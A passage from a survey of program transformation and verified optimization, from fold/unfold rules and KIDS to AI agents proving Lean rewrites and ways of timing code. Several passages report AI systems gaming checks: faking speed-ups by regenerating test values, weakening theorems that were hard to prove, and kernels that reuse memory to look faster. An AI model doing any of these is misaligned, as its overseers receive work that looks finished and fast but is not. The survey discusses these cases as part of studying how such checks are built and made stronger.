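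Zhu also proved a limit on how much the rules can speed up a program. They can reduce the depth of its recursion, meaning the length of its longest chain of calls, by at most a constant factor. The Fibonacci derivation stays within this limit because both versions have a depth of about n and the savings come from removing repeated calls. But a program that searches a sorted table of a million entries one by one can have a depth of a million, while binary search, which halves the table each time, has a depth of about 20. No derivation can turn the first program into the second, or insertion sort into merge sort, whatever new functions the programmer defines along the way. A programmer can still write merge sort directly and prove by induction that it is equivalent to insertion sort, but the rewrite rules don't help with either step.

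The limit also depends on how the first program is written. Bubble sort written as two nested loops has a depth proportional to n², so no sorting program derived from it can take less time than that. Zhu gives another version of bubble sort with a depth proportional to n, which avoids this limit. A programmer who starts with the clearest version may therefore unknowingly rule out a fast one.

### Calculating with whole lists

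In the 1980s, Richard Bird and Lambert Meertens developed a calculus whose laws apply to operations on whole lists. Each law needs only one proof, usually by induction, and a derivation then resembles school algebra.

A well-known example finds the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. For 2, −3, 4, −1, 2 the answer is 5, from the last three numbers. The obvious program adds up every run and takes the largest total, which needs time proportional to n³. The calculus leads to a much faster one:

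1. Group the runs by the position where they end. The answer is the largest of the best totals for each position.
2. To get the best total for a position, add the new number to the best total for the previous position, and replace the result with 0 if it is negative. (An empty run counts as 0.) This relies on the law max(a, b) + c = max(a + c, b + c), which lets the program add the new number once instead of adding it to every total.
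3. Another law combines the calculations for all positions into a single pass.

For the list above, the best totals are 2, 0, 4, 3 and 5, and the largest is 5. The new program takes time proportional to n.

A person still has to think of step 1, but the laws behind the other steps apply to many problems. The calculus had a narrower scope than some of its rivals. Boiten, van den Brand and colleagues note in *Ustopia Requirements* (1991) that people mostly used it for algorithms on lists and similar structures.

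### CIP and KIDS

Friedrich Bauer and Klaus Samelson started the CIP ("computer-aided, intuition-guided programming") project in Munich in 1975. The programmer would supply the ideas, and the computer would do the copying and checking. The project's language, CIP-L, could express both abstract specifications and efficient programs, so a whole derivation could be written in it.

The group also applied its tools to their successor, a transformation system called CIP-S. It specified the core of CIP-S in CIP-L and used an existing prototype to turn the specification into Pascal-level programs. By about 1990, however, only a pilot version of CIP-S was running. Boiten and colleagues observed that programmers usually transformed programs with pen and paper, and that published derivations often involved "cheating on essential details".

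KIDS, a system from the Kestrel Institute in California, got further. The institute's *KIDS (Kestrel Interactive Development System) Project* reports that the system was active from 1987 to 2001 and produced dozens of programs. A user first wrote a *domain theory*, which is a set of definitions and laws about the subject, and then a specification. The user then chose operations from a menu and pointed to the part of the program to change.

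*KIDS* (Smith, 1990) demonstrates this by finding every way to place eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. The user first asks for a search algorithm, and KIDS produces one that fills the board column by column and backs up when no square is safe. Further operations remove redundant checks. Another, *finite differencing*, makes the program keep a running record of the free rows and occupied diagonals so that it doesn't have to recompute them after each move. Finally, the user chooses to store these records as bits in a machine word.

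The first version took almost an hour to find all 92 solutions, and the last took less than a second. That speedup overstates the practical gain, because the first version was much worse than anything a good programmer would write. Smith said that KIDS could match the code of a competent programmer. The user made 16 decisions, and the derivation took about 15 minutes, not counting the time to write the domain theory.

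KIDS also produced schedulers for military transport. Smith, Parra and Westfold report in *Synthesis of Planning and Scheduling Software* that one could schedule 10,000 movements of cargo and passengers in one to three minutes. An existing planning tool took 2.5 hours, and two existing schedulers took 36 hours. The team had no direct access to some of these systems and relied on reported times, partly from different computers. The KIDS scheduler also handled fewer real-world complications than one of the slower systems. Even so, hardware alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference. Smith and colleagues credit the strong tests that KIDS derived for abandoning hopeless partial schedules and the specialized code that carried out those tests.

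The main drawback was that writing the domain theory was itself a large programming job. For a later scheduler, used by the US Air Force in the Pacific, the theory grew over several months to about 3,500 lines, while the program that KIDS derived from it had about 3,000. The team could reuse parts of the theory for other schedulers, and changing the theory and regenerating the code was safer than editing the code. But if the theory contained a mistake, the derived program would match the theory and still solve the wrong problem.

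Smith also wanted to use KIDS to develop KIDS. In 1990 he wrote that this would need much more general programming knowledge than the system had.

### Specializers applied to themselves

*Partial evaluation* requires less from the user. A partial evaluator, or *specializer*, takes a program and part of its input, and does in advance all the work that depends only on that part. Suppose a program calculates x to the power n by repeated multiplication. If n is always 3, a specializer can replace the loop with x × x × x.

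In symbols, if a program p takes two inputs, s and d, then spec(p, s) is a new program that takes only d and gives the same result as p(s, d). In 1971, the Japanese computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura saw what this implies for an *interpreter*, a program that runs other programs by reading them step by step. Let int be an interpreter and src a program for it to run. There are three *Futamura projections*:

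1. spec(int, src) is a compiled version of src. It does what the interpreter would do with src, but no longer has to read src.
2. spec(spec, int) is a compiler. Given any src, it produces spec(int, src).
3. spec(spec, spec) is a compiler generator. Given any interpreter, it produces the compiler in line 2.

The second and third projections apply the specializer to itself. This was hard to do usefully because a specializer with no advance information about which inputs will be available has to allow for every possibility, and the compilers it produces are huge and slow. Neil Jones, Peter Sestoft and Harald Søndergaard solved the problem in Copenhagen in the mid-1980s. Their system first marked the parts of a program that depended only on the known input, and the specializer then followed the marks. The system produced working compilers from interpreters, and a working compiler generator.

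Self-application therefore delivered what the equations promised, but it does not lead to endless improvement. Call the compiler generator cogen. Given the specializer as its input, it returns

cogen(spec) = spec(spec, spec) = cogen

so another round produces exactly the same program. Nor does cogen know any optimizations that spec did not. It produces the same compilers as spec(spec, int), only faster. The gain comes from doing predictable work in advance, and once that work is done, repeating the process has nothing left to remove.

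### Turchin's supercompiler

Valentin Turchin, a Soviet physicist and computer scientist who emigrated to the United States, developed a more powerful method called *supercompilation*. A supercompiler runs a program on inputs that are not fully known and follows every path the program could take. When a situation repeats an earlier one, the supercompiler makes the new program loop back to that point.

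For example, append(x, y) joins two lists by copying the items of x one by one and putting y at the end. To join three lists, a program might calculate append(append(x, y), z), which copies the items of x twice. A supercompiler names this expression h(x, y, z) and splits it into two cases. If x is empty, the result is append(y, z). If x has a first item a followed by the rest r, both calls to append put a at the front of their output, and what remains is append(append(r, y), z). This has the same form as the starting expression, so the result is a followed by h(r, y, z). The new program copies each item of x only once.

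The definition of h is a eureka, and the supercompiler found it by naming the expression it started with. This method does not produce the pair in the Fibonacci example, because the supercompiler reaches f(n + 1) and f(n) separately, treats each as another call to f, and ends up with the slow program again.

Turchin connected supercompilation with his theory of evolution. In his theory, a *metasystem transition* occurs when a new level of control forms above an existing system, as when animals with only fixed reflexes evolve the ability to learn. A supercompiler is one level above the program it analyzes, and a second supercompiler that analyzes the first is two levels above that program. Turchin hoped that computers could make such transitions repeatedly and take over much of the creative work in programming and mathematics.

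In 1996 he and two colleagues, Andrei Nemytykh and Victoria Pinchuk, reported a supercompiler that could be applied to itself, but the experiments involved small programs. One obstacle is that the situations a supercompiler analyzes can keep growing and never repeat exactly. It then has to *generalize*, or discard some information so that the new situation matches an old one. If it generalizes too early, it misses optimizations, and if it generalizes too late, it may never finish. Hamilton and Sørensen, in *Local Driving in Higher-Order Positive Supercompilation via the Ω-theorem*, describe three conflicting aims for any such technique: it should terminate, produce efficient programs and be efficient itself.

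### Why people had to stay involved

KIDS had more than 500 rules for reasoning about programs, but its users still needed rules it lacked. Smith found that most of the laws they needed were distributive laws, like the one for max and + above, and built a tool to derive some of them automatically. But every added rule increases the number of possible rewrites at each step, and Madden points out that this makes a more general system harder to automate. KIDS kept its searches short by leaving the major decisions to the user, and nearly all the fold and unfold systems in Madden's survey needed similar help.

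These difficulties make each other worse. A system with few laws misses improvements, but adding laws can create too many possible rewrites to search effectively, and a person who guides the search has to understand both the program and the laws. Some researchers therefore looked for ways to describe how to guide the search. *A Survey of Rewriting Strategies in Program Transformation Systems* (Visser, 2001) defines a *strategy* as an algorithm that chooses a path through the possible rewrites. A good strategy can automate a kind of derivation, but only if somebody already knows how to do it.

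### Rewriting without choosing an order

The plan survives in compilers in a much less ambitious form. They apply many small rewrites automatically, in an order their developers have tuned. GHC, the main Haskell compiler, also accepts rules from programmers. One common rule, a law of the Bird-Meertens calculus, replaces two passes over a list, the first applying g to every item and the second applying f to every result, with a single pass that applies both. GHC does not check that such rules are correct, so a wrong one can silently change what a program does.

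*Equality saturation* avoids choosing an order for the rewrites by keeping every version of an expression in a graph called an *e-graph*, as Denali did. Suppose a program calculates (a × 2) / 2, where a is a whole number of any size and division is exact. Even if one rule turns a × 2 into a left shift, the multiplication stays in the graph, so other rules can still find a × (2 / 2), then a × 1, then a. The process stops when the rules add nothing new or the graph reaches a size limit, and the optimizer then uses a cost model to pick the best expression.

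In 2021, Max Willsey and colleagues presented egg, a software library that made the technique much faster and easier to use. The tool Herbie uses egg to rewrite numerical formulas and reduce their rounding errors. Egg can also list the rules that connect the old expression to the new one, so a separate checker can verify the rewrite.

Both the correctness and the speed of the result depend on the rules. In signed eight-bit arithmetic, 100 × 2 wraps around to −56, and half of that is −28, so replacing (a × 2) / 2 with a would change the answer. An e-graph contains only the programs that the rules can derive from the original, so a user who wants the fast Fibonacci program still has to supply the idea of computing two consecutive Fibonacci numbers as a pair.

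### Deriving the rules from a semantics

In *Compiling by Proving*, Zhao, Hildenbrandt and colleagues (2025) derive new rewrite rules from a language's semantics instead of asking experts to write them. They use the K framework, in which a semantics is a set of rewrite rules that a computer can run directly. Running programs this way is convenient but slow. In the K semantics of the Ethereum Virtual Machine, which runs programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a single ADD instruction takes five rules. These rules check the stack, charge a fee, add the numbers, store the result and move on to the next instruction.

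The tool runs an instruction on unknown values and records every path as a graph, which serves as a proof of what the instruction can do. It then merges consecutive steps. If three steps lead from state A to state B and two lead from B to C, one rule can go directly from A to C. Where a path splits, the tool moves the test to the beginning, so each case becomes a single sequence it can merge. For ADD in the usual case, one rule replaces all five steps. The old rules remain available for cases the new one does not cover.

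The method resembles the first Futamura projection, with a formal semantics as the interpreter. It worked for 131 of the machine's 149 instructions and cut the rewriting steps for those by about 90%. On 2,756 standard tests, the new semantics ran 2.2 times as fast as the old one on average. When it ran programs on unknown values, as verification tools do, it was 1.4 times as fast.

Zhao and colleagues also compiled a whole Rust program into a single rule, which cut the time to run it on the K semantics from 2,438 seconds to 4.7. But the program only counts to 1,000 and takes no input, so a compiler can work out its execution beforehand. All these speed-ups are relative to running the formal semantics itself, which is far slower than running ordinary compiled code.

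The new rules are correct if K's execution engine, its solver and the merging procedure are correct. Users still have to specify where each unit of code begins and ends and how to recognize a loop. The method did not cover 18 instructions, including both jumps and all seven instructions that create, call or destroy contracts. The effects of these instructions are harder to confine to a single unit.

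## Can AI agents write faster programs and prove them equivalent?

Users of the fold and unfold systems had to supply the eureka steps, and users of KIDS had to supply the laws. An AI agent can attempt both jobs by writing a new algorithm and then searching for the lemmas that connect it to the old one. Ye and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, and Amazon Web Services, call this *agentic verified optimization*. Their agent was OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. It received a function f written in Lean and had to return a faster function f′ with a Lean proof that f = f′.

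Lean suits the task because it is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Proofs in Lean are about the same definitions that Lean compiles and runs. Lean's logic therefore provides a semantics that the prover can use, which Steunebrink's system lacked.

### The old program as the specification

Most work on AI-written optimizations checks them with tests, and an agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them without doing the intended task. Ye and colleagues cite a system whose apparent sixfold speed-up came from regenerating the test values instead of storing them.

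A written specification can have similar gaps. For example, a specification for sorting might require the output to be in order but not to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it and run very fast. The old program has no such gaps, because it gives a definite result for every input. It can also be the simplest version possible, since its speed does not matter.

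Proof also makes it safe to show the agent the inputs used to time its program. An agent that stored the answers to those inputs would still have to prove its program correct on all the others. Ye and colleagues still withheld the timing inputs to test whether the improvements were general.

The equality requirement works for functions whose whole effect is in the value they return. In Lean, this includes functions that update a state or raise exceptions. It does not work for functions that read files, use a network or call code in other languages, because Lean does not define what those operations do.

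### Four checks on each submission

Lean has several features that would let an agent appear to prove something without doing so. The acceptance checker therefore puts each submission into a fresh copy of the program and applies four checks:

1. *Build.* Everything already in the program must stay the same to the last byte, including f and the functions that call it. Otherwise, the agent could redefine f to match f′. The checker also makes the callers use f′ and confirms that the whole program still builds.
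2. *Axioms.* The proof may depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This stops an agent from adding "f = f′" as an axiom. It also rules out `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which relies on an axiom that can prove anything.
3. *Executability.* Lean lets programmers attach substitute code to a definition, so that proofs concern the definition while the compiled program runs the substitute. The checker rejects such substitutions, because the agent could prove a slow function correct and run a fast, wrong one.
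4. *Kernel-only checking.* The kernel is the part of Lean that checks each proof step. A command called `native_decide` settles a step by running compiled code instead, so the checker forbids it.

The checker also rejects definitions that would change what equality means for the data involved. In Rinard's project, Claude Code sometimes weakened a theorem that was hard to prove. Here the agent cannot do that, because the theorem always has the form f = f′ and the agent cannot change f.

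### From recursion to a table

One of the functions finds the length of a list's longest increasing subsequence. A subsequence is what remains after deleting any number of items. For the list 3, 1, 2, 4, the longest increasing subsequence is 1, 2, 4, so the function returns 3.

The old function tries both taking and skipping each item. It calls helper(list, prev), where prev is the last number taken. If the list starts with x and continues with rest, then

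helper(list, prev) = max(1 + helper(rest, x), helper(rest, prev)) if x > prev
helper(list, prev) = helper(rest, prev) otherwise

At the start there is no previous number, so the function may take any x. For an increasing list of n numbers, it explores 2<sup>n</sup> branches, which is more than a billion when n is 30.

The agent's version works backward from the end of the list and records, for each item, the length of the longest increasing subsequence that starts there.

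| Item | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Nothing follows the 4, so its length is 1. The 2 can come before the 4, so its length is 2. The 1 can come before the 2, so its length is 3. The 3 can come only before the 4, so its length is 2. The answer is the largest length, 3. For 30 numbers, this takes fewer than 500 table lookups.

The two programs go through the problem in such different ways that no simple equation relates their variables step by step. The agent connected them with a lemma. Let query(table, prev) be the largest length in the table among items greater than prev, or 0 if there are none. The lemma says that for every list and every prev,

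query(table(list), prev) = helper(list, prev)

For an empty list, both sides are 0. For a list that starts with x, assume that the lemma holds for the rest of the list:

1. The table's entry for x is 1 + query(table(rest), x). By assumption, this equals 1 + helper(rest, x).
2. The other entries give query(table(rest), prev), which equals helper(rest, prev).
3. If x > prev, the query returns the larger of these two numbers, and so does the helper. If not, both ignore x and return the second number.

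The final theorem only needs the case with no previous number. But step 1 applies the lemma with x as the previous number, so the lemma has to cover every value of prev. The proof of the small compiler for arithmetic expressions had to cover every stack for the same reason.

The Lean proof is about 30 lines long. On the 261 timing inputs, the total time fell from 1.4 seconds to 0.3 milliseconds, a speed-up of almost 4,500 times.

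### Results on small functions

This function comes from Verina, a collection of 189 small Lean programs. The agent found faster versions of 156 of them and proved every one equivalent. It tried each function once, then retried the 54 it had not improved and succeeded on 21 of them.

The geometric mean speed-up was 1.851, counting functions that did not improve as 1. The median was only 1.117; a few very large gains pull up the mean. The largest, a factor of 128,292, came from replacing a term-by-term sum with a formula, much as n(n + 1)/2 replaces 1 + 2 + … + n. That function alone raises the mean by about 6%. Only 38 functions became more than twice as fast, and many of the smaller gains could be timing errors.

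The agent often chose changes that were easy to prove equivalent. One function looked for a square root by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. The agent replaced the search with a function from Lean's mathematics library, which came with proved facts about square roots. This made the program 21 times as fast. Another function built a sequence in a list, which is slow to read by position. The agent kept the same steps but stored the numbers in an array, which made the program 125 times as fast. The proof only had to show that the array always held the same numbers as the list.

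Verina's programs probably make optimization look easier than it is, since they were written for correctness and mostly use lists even where an array would be faster. It is also unclear how much the proof requirement limited the agent's optimizations. When a proof attempt fails, the new program may be wrong, or the agent may have failed to find a proof, and Ye and colleagues did not run the same agent without the requirement.

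### Whole applications

Few real applications are written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues built Aqueduct, which translates C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean. Three agents translate each program using different strategies. Other agents then look for inputs on which the translations produce different outputs from one another or from the original, and repair agents fix the most accurate translation.

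The agent optimized 17 of these translations, producing 92 proved rewrites. All were faster than the functions they replaced, with a geometric mean speed-up of 1.864. Ye and colleagues also timed three typical uses of each whole application. Of these 51 scenarios, 47 became faster, but the mean speed-up was only 1.120.

The whole program speeds up less than the rewritten functions because it spends only part of its time in them. If those functions take up 20% of the running time and become twice as fast, the program still takes 90% of its original time, a speed-up of 1.11 times. The agent chose which functions to rewrite by reading the source code. Measuring where each program spent its time might have led to better choices.

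One of the better rewrites was in Cheat, a command-line tool for looking up short reference sheets. The translated function merged all the sheets into one list before searching it for a title. The agent's version searched backward from the end and stopped at the first match. The proof shows that it finds the same sheet even if several have the same title. The agent's version was 5.5 times as fast as the translated one and 20 times as fast as the Go original, which also merged all the sheets first.

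Only 15 of the 92 optimized functions ran faster than the matching original code, and on average the optimized applications took almost seven times as long to run as the original programs. The experiment is evidence that agents can prove optimizations correct in code structured like real software, but someone who wanted a fast version of Cheat or a similar tool would usually do better to keep the original.

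The proofs also show only that an optimized function does the same thing as its translation, including anything the translation got wrong. The translations themselves have only been tested against the original programs. Across the 40 programs that Aqueduct translated, the Lean versions passed 87.7% of the hidden tests that the originals passed, compared with 68.2% for a single agent working without Aqueduct. For the file archiver 7zip, Aqueduct's figure was 62.7%.

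Ye and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem for some Rust programs with Aeneas, a tool that translates part of Rust into Lean functions. An agent could rewrite the Rust code and prove that the Lean translations of the old and new versions are equal, and users would run the new Rust code. Ye and colleagues also point out that much of the Lean compiler is written in Lean. Agents could optimize it the same way, which would speed up the system that runs their own programs.

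### Language models with a solver as the gate

An automatic checker such as Alive2 saves the agent from writing a proof, but it can handle fewer programs. LPO, the superoptimizer described earlier, used Alive2 on short fragments without loops. Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) tried it on loops in *LLM-Vectorizer*. They asked GPT-4 to rewrite 149 test programs with vector instructions, which typically process eight numbers at once.

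For 125 of the 149 programs, GPT-4 found a version that gave the right results on random inputs. Alive2 verified 57 of these versions, or 38.2% of the 149. It showed that 37, almost 30% of those that had passed the tests, were wrong, and it could not decide about the other 31. In one case, the original loop read an array only when a condition failed, while GPT-4's version read eight elements of it on every pass. The extra reads can cause undefined behavior, which the tests did not detect.

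The 57 successes are conditional. Alive2 compared one iteration of each new loop with the matching iterations of the old one, and the team assumed that the arrays did not overlap and that the vector loop had no items left over at the end.

Fang, Kang and colleagues, in *LLM-VeriOpt*, used Alive2 to train a model as well as to check its answers. The model was small, with three billion parameters, and its task was to imitate and then improve on one of LLVM's optimization passes. In the basic version of the training, each answer earned the reward

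r = t × (1 + a × (1 + m)) + b

Here t is 1 if the answer has the right format, a is 1 if Alive2 accepts it, and m is 1 if it exactly matches the output of LLVM's own pass. Otherwise each is 0. The last term, b, measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the answer's text is to LLVM's output. A well-formatted wrong answer earns between 1 and 2 points, a verified answer at least 2, and an exact match 4. The similarity term gives the model some guidance while most of its answers are still wrong. A later stage of training rewarded speed instead of imitation.

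Training raised the rate at which the model produced new and verifiably correct code from less than 20% to 90%. The trained model's code ran 2.30 times as fast as unoptimized code, close to the 2.39 times achieved by LLVM's pass, and it beat the pass in about 20% of cases. When Alive2 rejects an answer or runs out of time, the compiler keeps the original code.

Training a model against a checker rewards any program the checker accepts, including wrong ones. Alive2 misses some bugs, so a model trained against it could in principle learn to produce those kinds of mistakes. Using the checker only to filter a model's answers does not carry this risk.

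Checking correctness also cannot make a weak optimizer useful. In *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, Singh, Feng and Saha (2026) trained a model to delay calculating a function's arguments until the function needs them. They accepted only rewrites that Alive2 had verified, and they observed no changes in behavior. But only 9.8% of their test programs ran at least about as fast as they did with the handwritten optimizer that supplied the training examples.

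*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) presents Trivet, a tool that keeps LLVM's language but replaces the solver with Lean. A language model either writes a Lean proof that a rewrite is a refinement or proposes a counterexample, and Lean checks either one. Trivet is meant to help with wide integers and long instruction sequences, which can make Alive2 run out of time.

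### Tests as the gate for GPU kernels

Machine learning depends on fast *GPU kernels*, programs that run in parallel on a graphics processor, but AI-written kernels often get only the weakest checks. Developers usually test them on a few random inputs of one fixed size and accept any kernel whose results are close to those of a slower reference program.

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, applied stricter tests to 2,638 AI-written kernels that an existing system had accepted. Of these, 1,043 (39.5%) failed in ways that rounding error could not explain.

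Most of these failures came from tests whose input included infinities and NaNs ("not a number", the result of calculations such as 0/0). The reference programs passed these values on, but 868 of the kernels returned ordinary numbers in some of those places. Without this check, the failure rate drops to 8.7%.

Whether the 868 kernels are wrong depends on what they were supposed to do. Shah and Shrestha argue that each was presented as a drop-in replacement for its reference program, so it had to handle every input as the reference does. The difference can matter in practice, because a NaN is often a sign that a model's training has gone wrong. But a developer who never expected such inputs might consider the kernel good enough. The 39.5% figure is therefore best read as the share of kernels that are not equivalent to their references, not the share that would fail in ordinary use.

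Some of the other kernels were clearly broken. One returned the same block of memory on every call, so a new result could overwrite an old one. This reuse was why the system had recorded it as four times faster than the reference. Another returned NaN when the input was a million. The usual test accepted 1,487 kernels that the stricter tests rejected, while the stricter tests accepted only 14 that the usual test rejected. The stricter tests also use a limited number of inputs, so they may have missed further errors.

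Equivalence can be proved for some kernels. *Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker* (Taneja, St. John and Serrino, June 2026) presents an early tool that reduces operations on *tensors* (arrays with any number of dimensions) to formulas about individual numbers and gives these to an SMT solver. The tool proved 16 optimized kernels equivalent to their originals. It also found bugs in two kernels that had passed numerical tests. One bug was a shortened constant whose effect was about a hundredth of the usual tolerance. So far the tool handles only kernels without loops.

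### Asking a model for its verdict

An easier alternative is to ask a language model whether two programs are equivalent. T-LLM, a code optimizer from 2026, combines a bounded checker with a language model as judge. Ye and colleagues report that its false-acceptance rate is 33.8%, which is far too high for deciding which optimizations to accept.

EquiBench, a benchmark of 2,400 program pairs, tests whether language models can tell if two programs are equivalent. It forms a chapter of Wei (2026), *Language Models for Program Reasoning and Optimization*. In EquiBench's two hardest categories, the highest accuracies among 19 models were 63.8% and 76.2%, while guessing would give 50%. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on two easier categories. The model scored 91% on pairs made by renaming variables and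 82% on pairs whose two programs were written by different people.

They also found that some models give the same answer almost every time. On pairs of human-written programs in the same language, one small Mistral model recognized all the equivalent pairs but only 2% to 3% of the non-equivalent ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would score about 50% while barely telling them apart.

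Stronger models do much better on small edits, but they can judge equivalence correctly without identifying the edit that breaks it. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) applied up to five automatic edits to short Python programs. The best model judged equivalence correctly 99.7% of the time. Another scored 94.7%, but when two programs differed, it identified the edit responsible only 54.4% of the time.

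Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, gave five recent models 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two unfamiliar languages. The models correctly judged the programs equivalent 90.6% of the time but produced an acceptable proof only 56.4% of the time. When they could revise their proofs using a proof checker's error messages, the second figure rose to 79.7%, with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both above 97%. The 90.6% probably overstates how well the models can judge equivalence, since a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%.

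Two programs each drew a row of the Mandelbrot set. One reset the variables x and y after finishing each pixel, and the other reset them just before starting the next. Opus correctly judged the programs equivalent, but wrongly claimed in its explanation that x and y matched at the start of every pass of the outer loop. They can differ between pixels, when only one program has reset them. When it had to write a proof, Opus gave a correct invariant with separate cases for the first pixel, the gap between pixels and the end of the row.

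An accepted proof in this study could still leave some claims to a solver, which checked loops only up to a bound. These claims covered 16% of the program statements in GPT-6.1 Sol's accepted first attempts and 94% in those of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model.

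## If correctness is proved, how is the speed-up established?

The equivalence proofs in the last section cover every input, but they do not show whether the new program is faster. The semantics of Lean or C determines what value a program returns, not how long a particular processor takes to run it. Most developers therefore predict or measure the running time. A few researchers have proved theorems about running time, and each theorem depends on a simplified model of the machine.

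### What the semantics leaves out

A modern processor works on several instructions at once in a *pipeline*. It starts some of them early, predicts which way branches will go, and keeps recently used data in small, fast memories called *caches*. These techniques don't change a program's results, so a semantics of results can ignore them, but they do affect its running time.

*uiCA* (Abel and Reineke, 2021) gives an example for Intel's Skylake processors in which counting instructions would favor the slower version. When copies of a certain short instruction sequence follow one another in memory, each copy takes 3.44 clock cycles on average. When the sequence runs in a loop instead, each pass takes one cycle, even though the loop requires an additional jump instruction. The processor spends time working out where the instructions in the copies begin, whereas in the loop it reuses instructions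 it has already decoded.

The time can also depend on the data. Bastian, Dutilleul and colleagues (2024), in *CesASMe and Staticdeps*, measured a pair of instructions that took 1, 9 or 19 cycles depending on the memory addresses in two registers. The pair ran slower when one instruction had to wait for the other to finish using the same memory.

A verified optimization can therefore be a poor choice. The programs that Singh and colleagues optimized and verified with Alive2 took 0.218 seconds on average, compared with 0.110 seconds for those produced by the handwritten optimizer. Delaying a calculation saves time if the program rarely needs the result, but otherwise the bookkeeping can take more time than the delay saves.

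Proofs can help with speed indirectly. Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha (2026), in *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization*, prove that certain run-time checks can never fail and then remove them. In a program for the SHA-256 hash function, seven such proofs allowed the compiler to unroll an important loop, which made the program 1.105 times as fast. They still had to measure the gain, because it depended more on where the removed checks were than on how many were removed.

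### Counting and predicting

The cheapest way to estimate speed is to add up the typical times of the instructions, as STOKE does. This ignores the fact that instructions overlap. Abel and Reineke suggest a formula that allows for some overlap on Skylake:

cycles = max(n / 4, r / 2, w)

Here n is the number of instructions, r the number of memory reads and w the number of memory writes. The processor can decode four instructions, perform two reads and perform one write per cycle, and the formula assumes that the slowest of these activities determines the total. For 8 instructions with 2 reads and 3 writes, the activities take 2, 1 and 3 cycles, so the estimate is 3 cycles. On a standard set of code fragments, this formula was wrong by 17% on average, while LLVM's much more complicated predictor, llvm-mca, was wrong by 28%.

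Llvm-mca simulates a processor using tables that LLVM's developers maintain. *Ithemal* (Mendis, Renda and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a neural network trained on measured times. In the paper's tests, Ithemal's average error was 8% to 9%, compared with 18% to 24% for llvm-mca. In one example, 100 repetitions of an instruction that sets a register to zero took 32 cycles. Ithemal predicted 35, while llvm-mca predicted 100 because it did not model a shortcut that Intel processors use for this instruction.

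Abel and Reineke's simulator, uiCA, includes many details of Intel processors that they discovered by experiment. Its predictions for short fragments are usually within about 1%. Like the other tools, it assumes that the data is already in the cache and that the processor predicts every branch correctly.

Bastian and colleagues tested the tools on 3,500 *kernels*, here meaning the main loops of numerical programs, and found much larger errors. Both sets of results in this table are for Skylake processors:

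| Tool | Average error on short fragments (Abel and Reineke) | Average error on kernels (Bastian and colleagues) | Kendall's tau on kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| uiCA | 0.5% | 29.6% | 0.58 |
| llvm-mca | 15.6% | 36.7% | 0.57 |
| Ithemal | 8.3% | 57.0% | 0.39 |

Kendall's tau measures how accurately a tool ranks programs. It is 1 if the tool puts every pair in the right order, and 0 if it gets half of them right. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.58 means 79% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.39 means about 70%.

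The main cause of these errors was instructions that wait for a value that an earlier instruction wrote to memory. When Bastian and colleagues gave uiCA information about these dependencies, its error fell to 19.2% and its tau rose to 0.81. Cache misses do not explain the errors, because the team had excluded kernels with many cache misses.

New processors also require new models. In *Microarchitectural comparison and in-core modeling of state-of-the-art CPUs*, Laukemann, Wellein and Hager (2024) tested llvm-mca on three recent server processors. llvm-mca's average error was 16% on AMD's processor, 35% on Intel's and 52% on Nvidia's.

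An optimizer mainly needs its predictor to rank versions of a program correctly, and a small average error does not guarantee that. Suppose two versions take 100 and 104 cycles. If the predictor's estimate is 3% too high for the faster version and 3% too low for the slower one, it predicts 103 and about 101 cycles, and the optimizer chooses the slower version. *On the Limits of Machine-Learned Ranking for Modern Microarchitectural Policies* (2026) reports that learned models can have good average accuracy and still rank closely matched options wrongly.

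Predictors are more useful for discarding clearly bad candidates. *Schedules Are Solvable Symbols* (2026) describes a compiler whose cost model overestimates the speed of some configurations. The model still narrows the search to good ones, and the candidates it selects perform well when measured.

### Timing the program

Timing a program on a real machine avoids the errors of a model but introduces noise. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) timed 500 pairs of identical programs with a standard benchmarking tool. The "new" program appeared to be 1.12 times as fast on average, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speed-up of 1.91.

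Part of the 1.12 may come from averaging ratios. Suppose the old and new programs are identical, but a disturbance doubles the old program's time in one pair of runs and the new program's time in another. The measured speed-ups are then 2 and 0.5, and their ordinary average is 1.25. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1.

Noise is a particular problem for a system that tries many candidates and keeps the fastest. With measurements this noisy, about one in 20 useless rewrites would appear nearly twice as fast. An equivalence proof would not rule them out, because they are equivalent to the original program too.

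Shypula and colleagues avoided the noise by running programs on gem5, a detailed processor simulator that gives the same time on every run of a program. But the times are for a simulated Skylake processor, and gem5 runs programs much more slowly than a real processor does. They needed more than 42 million simulations to label their data.

Ye and colleagues used real hardware and *paired trials*. Their procedure was:

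1. Keep the test on one processor core, and let both programs warm up.
2. Choose how many times to repeat the workload in each trial.
3. Run the old and new programs one after the other, nine times, alternating which goes first.
4. Check that their outputs match.
5. Divide the old program's median time by the new program's median time.

Alternating the order protects against gradual changes, such as a processor slowing down as it heats up. Suppose two identical programs take 100 milliseconds at first, and every run takes 1 millisecond longer than the one before. If all nine runs of the old program come first, the medians are 104 and 113 milliseconds, so the new program appears to take 9% longer. With alternating pairs, the medians are 108 and 109, a difference of less than 1%. Using medians limits the effect of a few very slow runs.

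Repeating a measurement does not correct a mistake in the method. Abel and Reineke point out that a Skylake processor needs at least half a cycle to run any fragment that accesses memory. A published set of measurements gave shorter times for almost 20,000 such fragments, partly because the timing program did not repeat the small ones enough times within each measurement. A simple safeguard is to time a program against an identical copy of itself and check that the measured speed-up is close to 1.

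### From one function to the whole program

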